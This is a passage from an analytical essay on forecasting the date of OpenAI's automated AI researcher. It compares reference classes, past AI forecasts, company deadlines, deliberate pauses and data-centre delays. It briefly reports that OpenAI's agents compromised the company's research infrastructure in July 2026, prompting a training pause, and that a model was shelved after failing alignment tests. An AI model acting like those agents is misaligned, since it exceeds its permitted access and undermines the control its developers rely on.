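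Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view" to reduce the confusion. He had heard people apply it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods and even the sense that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only 20% of uses involved a reference class. His main worry was that people were using the good reputation of reference class forecasting to justify methods with less evidence behind them. One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term. Another commenter kept using the distinction between inside and outside views to separate arguments about mechanisms from arguments about patterns.

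Kokotajlo's narrower terms are helpful for forecasting AI dates because they make double counting easier to notice. Extending a trend and correcting for bias are separate operations, and a forecaster who calls both "the outside view" may correct a trend without asking whether it needed correcting. Kokotajlo's example of bias correction is someone who doubles a timeline because things generally take longer than people expect, while admitting that they should look for data. Overrun records are an obvious source. But he reserves "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and calls looser comparisons analogies. By that standard, applying software delays to an AI lab is partly an analogy, however many software projects the records contain.

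### Apollo, fusion power and self-driving cars

Daniel Kahneman recommended trying several reference classes. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he says that a forecast is probably more or less right if the classes agree, but that the forecaster needs to think more if they don't. Using three well-known technology efforts as reference classes produces very different dates for OpenAI's automated AI researcher.

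Kennedy promised in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, which gave NASA 103 months, and the landing took 98. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 2022 a laser experiment in California released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel, but 71 years after the prediction no fusion plant supplies an electricity grid. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

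| Comparison | Planned or predicted time | Actual time | Ratio | Date for OpenAI's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 103 months | 98 months | 0.95 | February 2028 |
| Self-driving cars, first public service | 60 months | 97 months | 1.62 | September 2029 |
| Self-driving cars, wherever people drive | 60 months | Over 171 months | Over 2.85 | After September 2032 |
| Fusion power on the grid | 20 years | Over 71 years | Over 3.55 | After May 2034 |

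Self-driving cars appear twice because the answer depends on what counts as finished. Waymo now carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, with fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to its own safety analyses. By Brin's standard, the technology has arrived in those cities. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

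The gap between first limited use and general use may be smaller for AI research than for self-driving cars, because a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, whereas a driving error can kill someone. Narayanan thinks that AI agents work best where mistakes do little harm, which is why he finds tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online. But an automated researcher with access to a lab's own systems can also make harmful mistakes, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised the company's research infrastructure in July 2026.

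Choosing among the three comparisons requires judging what work remains. Apollo is the best match if the remaining problems are engineering problems that money can solve, fusion if a workable method is still missing, and self-driving cars if early versions work but making them dependable takes years. Only someone who studies AI itself can judge which is true, so a forecaster who picks one comparison is mostly relying on an inside view.

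*Multitudinous outside views* makes a similar point about forecasting a pandemic. The best reference class was clear in retrospect, but that did not help anyone choose it beforehand. The essay also suggests that Hanson would probably class AI with supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI has since attracted enormous investment, so it would no longer fit that class.

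A forecaster can avoid choosing between Apollo, self-driving cars and fusion by using a distribution wide enough to include all three. In the lognormal used for OpenAI's target, Apollo's ratio is at the 18th percentile, the first public self-driving service is at the 56th, and fusion is already past the 95th. Someone who thinks AI research has more than a small chance of turning out like fusion should give more probability to very late dates, and can do so without moving the median much.

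## The case for using AI's own forecasting record instead

Past forecasts of AI progress are a closer comparison for an AI lab than Apollo, fusion, self-driving cars, dams or payroll systems. These forecasts concern the same technology, cover discoveries as well as engineering, and in several cases come from the people who now forecast automated AI research. An analyst can also turn them into overrun ratios, which fall below 1.0 when an advance comes early.

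### How two authors graded their own scenario

The most detailed scorecard covers *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that contains numerical predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared 15 of these predictions with events. They estimated a pace for each one, with 1.0 meaning that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They averaged the results within each category, then combined the categories to get an overall pace of about 0.65. At that pace, each interval in the scenario would take about 1.5 times as long (1/0.65).

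Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they consider computing power less central to tracking progress. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so giving every prediction equal weight raises the mean pace to 75% and the median to 84%, or ratios of 1.3 and 1.2.

Individual results varied more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the story predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not June as predicted, while its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. Progress on this measure was 66% as fast as the story's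 original graph predicted. That graph contained an error, and progress was 104% as fast as a corrected version predicted.

The overall score rose with later data, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, a ratio between 1.1 and 1.4. But it had dropped some older predictions by then, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, which contained the large miss on SWE-bench. Part of the improvement may come from scoring a different set of predictions.

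Even with the original 65% figure, the ratio for 2025 was much nearer 1.0 than 1.5 when measured against Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. *AI 2027* is set in Kokotajlo's most likely year, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. At 65% of the story's pace, the run from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, so events were close to his schedule or somewhat behind it. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so events were ahead of his schedule.

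### Medians that moved later, then earlier

The same group has published enough dated forecasts to show how its views changed. In the table, AGI refers to the group's milestone of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team and no AI.

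| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Forecast dates moved later in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that models would handle eight-hour programming tasks by August. They did not, although the length of task they could handle was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt and moved his AGI median to the end of 2029. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the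 group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

In April 2026 the group reversed direction and moved its forecast earlier, because programming agents had improved faster than it expected. AI Futures Project's stated reasons include new measurements, such as a shorter doubling time for task length, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but he reduced this to one-year tasks after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three years is about 1.6 doublings longer than one year, so at four months per doubling this judgement alone accounts for about six months of the total shift of roughly a year and a half.

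The August update moved the medians only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating three trends gave similar dates for the Automated Coder: task length, company revenue, and the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario they had graded as running late. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in their most aggressive forecast.

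Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

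Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but later decided that people were updating too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the findings concern automating AI research and provide no evidence about the further step to superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks shorter timelines are right but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

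Kokotajlo's longer record partly supports those who would stretch AI dates. In December 2022 his AGI median was 2027, about four and a half years away. In January 2026 it was almost five years away, so the date was no closer after three years. Lifland's record points the other way. In 2021 his AGI median was 2060, and five years later it was 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, he had been adjusting for a suspected bias towards short timelines among people drawn to AI safety. If his later forecasts are roughly right, that adjustment was much too large.

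### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions about world events). Superforecasters expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI specialists expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025, about three years after the tournament, so the ratios of actual to forecast time were roughly 0.2 and 0.4. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on academic benchmarks.

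Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, the most influential model of its time, estimated how much computation would be needed to train a transformative AI by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Her median arrival date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. In a retrospective, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the 2027 scenario, found that she had come close on the growth of spending and the price of computing but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. She assumed about 30% a year, and Alexander puts it at about 200%.

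Such an error compounds. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of progress in image recognition and had said this was the input she trusted least.

Surveys of researchers have moved in the same direction. In 2022, AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast was even odds by 2060. In a larger survey of 2,778 researchers a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date for even odds was 2047. Because that milestone is still ahead, the revision shows only that many experts came to think their field's earlier forecasts were too late. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation,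 the researchers gave even odds by 2116.

Cotra has continued to underestimate AI's programming ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast she made in January 2026. At the time, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours half the time, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which was more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. The estimate is very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to test such models. Still, she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

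### Benchmarks, revenue and research speed

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so the group was bullish. The last column shows the actual gain as a percentage of the forecast gain.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
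|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
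| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest errors were outside the benchmarks. Forecasters expected about half the revenue the companies achieved and far more public concern than appeared. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a current figure, growth at the top of the range many respondents cited would have given only $19.2 billion.

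These results complicate the earlier impression that AI beats forecasts of test scores but disappoints in everyday use, because revenue, a crude measure of use, grew faster than even this group expected.

The survey had no question about how much AI was speeding up real research, the quantity that matters most for forecasting when AI research will be automated. RE-Bench comes closest, because its scale sets human experts' performance at 1.0. However, its tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas a lab's researchers work with millions of lines of code and many experiments at once. Epoch AI warns that a high score doesn't imply AI can automate research.

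Assessments of research speed have been unstable. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the speed-up in AI software research to be behind their scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. In November an estimate derived from METR's work put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario placed that level of contribution about 24 months after publication, and it took about 19, a ratio of 0.8.

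### Errors on both sides

Builders' errors mostly fall on one side, with eight in ten large dams finishing late. The best-known AI forecasts have missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Ratio of actual to expected time |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, mathematics gold medal | 0.2 |
| AI specialists in 2022, mathematics gold medal | 0.4 |
| Cotra, agents mastering tasks of up to a few hours | 0.5 |
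| The 2027 scenario, speed-up due to AI by November 2026 | 0.8 |
| The 2027 scenario, overall pace in 2025 | 1.5 |

Kokotajlo's distinction between lists of steps and trends may explain the difference, since a forecaster can set a growth rate too low as easily as too high. Cotra's report included many steps, but one growth rate caused most of the error.

Lifland's forecast is a small test of stretching a model's date. In April 2025 his group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown problems. This stretched the forecast from about 44 months to about 62, a ratio of 1.4, which is an ordinary correction for construction projects. In August 2026 he was glad he had done it, because 2030 looked closer to the truth. Three months later he and his colleagues expected a more demanding milestone in 2027, which would make even the uncorrected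 date too late. The correction thus went from looking wise to looking harmful in three months, and the test is still open because neither milestone has arrived.

A forecaster who accepts AI's own record could use a lognormal distribution with a median ratio of 1.0, meaning no overall tendency to be early or late, and a log standard deviation of 0.7, about the spread of the five ratios in the table. Given that no automated AI researcher had appeared by early December 2026, this distribution gives OpenAI a 42% chance of meeting its March 2028 target, with a median date of July 2028. The distribution based on overrun records gave 20% and June 2029. The 90th percentile moves only from September 2032 to February 2032, because the wider spread offsets the earlier median. This calculation applies outsiders' errors to a company's own target, and companies may err differently.

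### A short record with few independent forecasts

A naive fit to the five ratios would give a median of about 0.55, but the table is biased toward early arrivals. If a 2022 forecast put an event in 2035, we may already know that the date was too late, but we can't yet know that it was too early. With a ratio of 1.5, the gold medal would have arrived in about 2042, too late to appear in the table. The first long-range forecasts to enter the record are therefore those whose events happened sooner than predicted. The record of builders' delays has a similar selection bias because it leaves out cancelled projects.

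The survey for 2025 and the scenario's predictions for that year avoid this problem because they had fixed closing dates. Their errors were mixed, which supports a median ratio near 1.0 better than one of 0.55. But both cover little more than a year of progress, and a forecaster who is right about next year's benchmarks can still be badly wrong about 2030. In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 did about as well as those with longer timelines, so good scores for 2025 give little help in choosing between their long-run forecasts.

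The forecasts also share people and data. Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Futures Project. Cotra finished third in the survey and now works at METR, whose measurements underlie several of the other forecasts. Kokotajlo set one of the inputs to his August forecast partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. The three methods whose agreement impressed him were less independent than they seemed, because the same forecasters chose the inputs to all of them. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views.

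The shift in November shows the same dependence among more forecasters. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their timelines after METR's report, and thinks many of them should have done so months earlier based on what the labs had already disclosed. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, many of these forecasts are wrong for the same reason. Ten forecasters who changed their dates after reading the same report therefore provide much less evidence than ten dams with different builders.

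No forecast of fully automated AI research has resolved yet. The closest test is the AI Futures Project's expectation of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If none exists when 2028 begins, that will count only moderately against the group's latest method, because the group called the milestone likely rather than certain. If labs or governments hold back development next year, the date could pass without showing whether the forecast was too early.

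## Whether AI companies have met their own dates

Companies have set few dates for automated AI research, and only one has come due. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced a September 2026 target for an automated research intern, and on 6 September 2026 it said it had met that target. That gives an overrun ratio of 1.0. How useful this ratio is for forecasting the March 2028 target depends on what OpenAI promised, who checked the result and how other company dates have turned out.

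### The research intern

Press reports disagreed about whether OpenAI's two dates were plans or predictions. In the livestream, OpenAI (2025) presented them as internal goals, and Pachocki said the company was planning its work around them. An overrun ratio can therefore apply to them much as it does to the estimate in a business case. But Pachocki added that the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said the company had set goals and "missed them miserably before". Neither said how much time, if any, the dates allowed for setbacks.

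Descriptions of the intern changed over the following months. The table draws on the livestream, Heaven's interview in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), and OpenAI's post declaring success.

| Date | What the intern would do |
|---|---|
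| October 2025 | Meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers, using a significant amount of computing power |
| March 2026 | Take on a small number of specific research problems by itself, including tasks that would take a person a few days |
| April 2026 | Work mostly autonomously on a specific technical idea that a researcher supplies |
| September 2026 | Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

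In March, six months before the deadline, Pachocki was already talking about tasks that take a few days, so OpenAI did not invent that criterion to fit the result. Other parts of the goal did become easier, since working under human direction is less demanding than working alone. The October goal also required the intern to speed up research, which the September definition does not. OpenAI did report that its data fit a common impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating their work, but it cautioned that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as its counts of code and experiments.

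OpenAI made the measurements itself, partly by using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It did not say what success rate would qualify a system as an intern, and its agents still needed frequent human steering on tasks of four to eight hours. The other favourable verdict also came from inside OpenAI, whose researcher Noam Brown told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

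OpenAI probably delivered on time roughly what it had described by the spring. Its ratio of 1.0 is still weaker evidence than the same ratio for a bridge, because OpenAI set the goal, wrote the final definition and judged the result. A company that does all three will seldom record a ratio far above 1.0.

### Other dates from OpenAI and Anthropic

The next table lists well-known public promises and forecasts from OpenAI and Anthropic since mid-2024. Each was about a specific model or level of automation and had at least a rough date, which has now passed. These are the cases people remember, so their average means little. The table also omits delays at other companies. For example, Elon Musk promised xAI's Grok 3 for the end of 2024, but it was released in February 2025.

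| Promise or forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | By the end of 2024 | Anthropic never released it; Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025 | None, or 1.7 if Opus 4 counts |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024 | Around the end of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 12 February 2025 | Within weeks | 27 February 2025 | About 1.0 |
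| AI writing 90% of code (Amodei) | 10 March 2025 | June to September 2025 | At Anthropic, between October 2025 and September 2026 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | 31 March 2025 | June 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 4 April 2025 | In "a few months" | 7 August 2025 | 1.4 if "a few" means three |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | 28 October 2025 | September 2026 | 6 September 2026 | 1.0 |

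Most of these ratios would be ordinary for software projects. But companies usually announce a model when it is nearly ready, which hides earlier delays. GPT-4.5 arrived 15 days after Altman promised it within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024, however, that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected it around the middle of that year, about eight months before its actual release. OpenAI announced its two research milestones much further in advance than any of these models.

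GPT-5 was delayed by a common engineering problem. In April 2025 Altman said that combining OpenAI's different models into one system was harder than expected. He also expected the extra time to make the model much better than OpenAI had first planned, so the project's scope grew as well as its schedule.

Claude 3.5 Opus resembles the cancelled projects that are missing from the IT records. In November 2024, after Anthropic had removed the model from its website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to release it but would not commit to a timetable. Anthropic then moved on to another generation of models. The ratio is 1.7 if Claude Opus 4 counts as the delayed model, but it can't be calculated if Claude 3.5 Opus counts as cancelled.

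Amodei's forecast about code is the hardest to score. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant. Across the whole software industry, AI's share was well below 90% in September 2025. That October, he said the forecast had come true at Anthropic, though not on every team. The first company-wide figure above 90% came in October 2026, when Infobae reported that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude models had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

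The ratio of actual to predicted time, counting from March 2025 and using the six-month end of Amodei's range, is about 1.2 based on the October 2025 claim and 3.0 based on the September 2026 figure. The true ratio for Anthropic as a whole is probably between the two, because the company may have passed 90% months before the period covered by the filing. Amodei was also predicting, not scheduling a project, and his forecast depended partly on how quickly programmers would change their habits.

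### Delays that companies chose

OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was late for two reasons. In June 2025 Altman postponed it because his researchers had found something unexpected that he thought was worth the wait. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests. An overrun ratio combines the two delays, but a forecaster may want to separate them because a company can recover from a technical problem by working harder or finding a better method, while a safety delay lasts as long as the company or a government wants.

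The clearest deliberate stop came a year later, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 20 July 2026 the company shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for experiments with its Astra models went to testing the new safeguards. OpenAI still declared the research intern finished a month later, so either the intern's schedule had some slack or the pause did not affect the remaining work.

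The new rules may cause a longer delay than the pause did. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. This requirement could slow every later model a little, or stop one altogether. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

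OpenAI shelved the model partly by choice, because it set the standard, and partly because its researchers failed to build a model that met it. Similarly, when a reactor fails an inspection, the repair time counts toward its overrun. The effect on automated research is less clear, because a company can use a model internally without selling it.

Anthropic's delay was more fully voluntary. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards of security and alignment and said that no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training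 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he had already called for a slowdown in a September essay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is only about 5% of OpenAI's 29-month schedule. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

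A repeated delay has a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training each new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested 14-day and 60-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Even 126 days would be only 14% of OpenAI's planned 29 months, and some of that delay would probably come after the automated AI researcher had arrived.

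### Do construction records include deliberate stops?

Construction records usually include delays from decisions to stop or redesign a project, because researchers measure from one calendar date to another whatever happened in between. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility, stopped building its Watts Bar 2 reactor in 1985, resumed in 2007 and began commercial operation in 2016. Anyone calculating its overrun would count the 22 idle years. American regulators also ordered changes to unfinished reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The 64% average delay for nuclear reactors therefore probably includes the effects of some such decisions as well as bad planning.

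Applying a ratio of 1.5 to OpenAI's date therefore already allows for some deliberate interruptions, and adding six weeks for each new pause would double-count some of that delay. The AI Futures Project's medians exclude deliberate slowdowns, so a forecaster who wants a calendar date from them has to add the pauses.

Builders usually stop work because money runs out, demand falls or a court or regulator intervenes, whereas an AI company may stop because of its own safety concerns, which may grow as its project nears completion. Pachocki, who announced the March 2028 date, now expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry agrees on safety standards. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as saying that confidence in monitoring will increasingly be the bottleneck for AI progress. If he is right, pauses will become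 more frequent as the target date approaches.

Pauses could also become much longer. Lifland argues that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk from superintelligence very small, and he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so they aren't evidence of how likely a pause of several years is.

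Outsiders can't forecast short pauses well either, because companies have no common rule for when to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that AI needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Until companies adopt such a rule, deliberate delay is another reason to give more probability to very late dates.

### Data centres are construction projects

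Part of an AI company's work is itself a megaproject. In the October 2025 livestream, Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure, costing about $1.4 trillion over many years. He hoped eventually to build one gigawatt a week. The company's most advanced site was in Abilene, Texas, where thousands of people were working on construction.

The three large computing sites below have public dates for both the plan and the result. They show different outcomes but are not a representative sample.

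| Site | Plan | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | In May 2024, Musk told investors he wanted it running by autumn 2025 | Running by early September 2024 | About 0.2 |
| Abilene, first two buildings | Work began in June 2024, with power due in the first half of 2025 | Both in operation by the end of September 2025 | About 1.25 |
| Aurora supercomputer, Argonne National Laboratory | In March 2019, the US government announced it for 2021 | Open to researchers worldwide in January 2025 | About 2.1 |

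xAI's Colossus shows how fast a determined company can build. By xAI's account, suppliers expected the project to take 24 months, and its own team installed 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. But xAI used an empty factory instead of constructing a building. It also avoided waiting for a full grid connection by bringing in mobile gas turbines, which drew complaints about air pollution. Other companies can do the same only while turbines and suitable buildings are available.

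Abilene was slightly late, but the delay mattered less than the ratio suggests. Chips began arriving in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early training work there by July. Unlike a bridge, a data centre can be put to use one hall at a time, so the date of full completion overstates how long researchers had to wait.

The Aurora supercomputer was late mainly because Intel had trouble manufacturing the advanced processors it needed, and extra construction work could not make up for the missing chips. Its designers had already replaced an earlier plan for a much less powerful version, due in 2018. AI companies have had similar but milder trouble with chips. In 2024 a design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell chips reduced the number of usable chips produced, reportedly causing a delay of around three months.

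Grid connections can take even longer. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the utility Dominion Energy had told developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres, that big new sites might wait up to seven years for power. A company could finish a building there on time and still have no electricity to run it. Such delays depend on other customers and on power lines, so a lab's research skill won't shorten them much.

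A late site delays research only to the extent that the lab can't use other computing power instead. Suppose a new site is meant to supply 30% of a lab's computing power and opens six months late, leaving the lab with 70% of the power it planned for those months. Suppose also, for illustration, that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of computing power. The lab then works at 84% of its planned speed and loses about one month. But if an automated AI researcher requires a training run that only the new site can handle, the lab loses all six months.

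OpenAI could also move computing power away from less important research, as it moved work between models in August 2026. But Pachocki expects much of the coming progress to require far more computing power. In the livestream, he said that models could use orders of magnitude more computation on each problem, and that using entire data centres would be reasonable for a problem that really matters. The more the automated AI researcher relies on computation at that scale, the more directly the construction records apply to its date.

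### Updating the median ratio

A forecaster can use the AI companies' record to adjust the median ratio of 1.5 taken from other industries. If the forecaster starts with that ratio and a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, the odds are about two to one that the typical ratio for AI companies lies between 1.1 and 2.0, which is roughly the range of averages in the project records.

The forecaster then adds two observations. The research intern has a ratio of 1.0, and the scenario *AI 2027* has a ratio of 1.54 because its authors judged that events in 2025 moved at 65% of the predicted pace. Both observations have a log standard deviation of 0.5, the spread assumed earlier for individual projects.

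Each figure is weighted by one over its variance. The prior has a weight of 1/0.3², or 11.1, and each observation has a weight of 1/0.5², or 4. The updated median on the log scale is

(11.1 × ln 1.5 + 4 × ln 1.0 + 4 × ln 1.54) / (11.1 + 4 + 4) ≈ 0.326

which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.39. The standard error falls from 0.30 to 0.23. For OpenAI's target, the median date moves from June to March 2029, and the chance of finishing on time rises from 21% to 26%, before any allowance for the time already passed.

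The change is small because the prior still has 58% of the weight and one observation is almost the same as the prior. Nearly all of the change comes from the intern. The table shows how the result varies when the most doubtful cases are treated differently.

| Evidence used | Median ratio | Median date for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1.50 | June 2029 |
| Prior, intern and *AI 2027* | 1.39 | March 2029 |
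| The same, with the intern's log standard deviation doubled to 1.0 | 1.47 | May 2029 |
| All three, plus Amodei's code forecast at 1.2 | 1.35 | February 2029 |
| All three, plus Amodei's code forecast at 3.0 | 1.58 | August 2029 |

Anyone who thinks OpenAI would have declared success in September almost regardless of what it had built can reasonably double the standard deviation for the intern. Adding Amodei's forecast can move the median in either direction, depending on when AI's share of Anthropic's code passed 90%. The evidence is therefore too limited to show whether AI companies keep to their dates better or worse than other organisations.

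The two main observations are also only roughly comparable with each other and with the construction records. The intern was a company's own goal, due in less than a year. *AI 2027* was an outside forecast that its authors considered faster than their median expectations, and its ratio averages progress on several measures instead of timing one finished project. The two observations are not independent either, since both depend on the same few companies. Goals with short deadlines also come due first, and a company that can forecast its progress ten months ahead may not be able to do so 29 months ahead.

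If we start again from the prior alone, the median ratio falls below 1.2 only after four independent on-time results like the intern. OpenAI is unlikely to have four such results before March 2028, because its only other dated research milestone is the automated AI researcher itself.

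## Whether research that speeds itself up shrinks a delay

Multiplying OpenAI's 29 months by 1.4 or 1.5 assumes that the company works at about the same speed from start to finish. That is roughly true of building a dam, because a half-built dam doesn't help crews finish the rest. But AI models write code and run experiments for the people who develop the next models, so a lab that discovers extra work late in its project may get through it faster than it could have at the start.

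### How growing speed absorbs extra work

Suppose W years of work remain at today's speed, and speed grows as e^(gt), where t is time in years and g is the growth rate. The amount of work the lab finishes by time T is the area under the speed curve:

∫₀ᵀ e^(gt) dt = (e^(gT) − 1) / g

Setting this equal to W and solving for T gives

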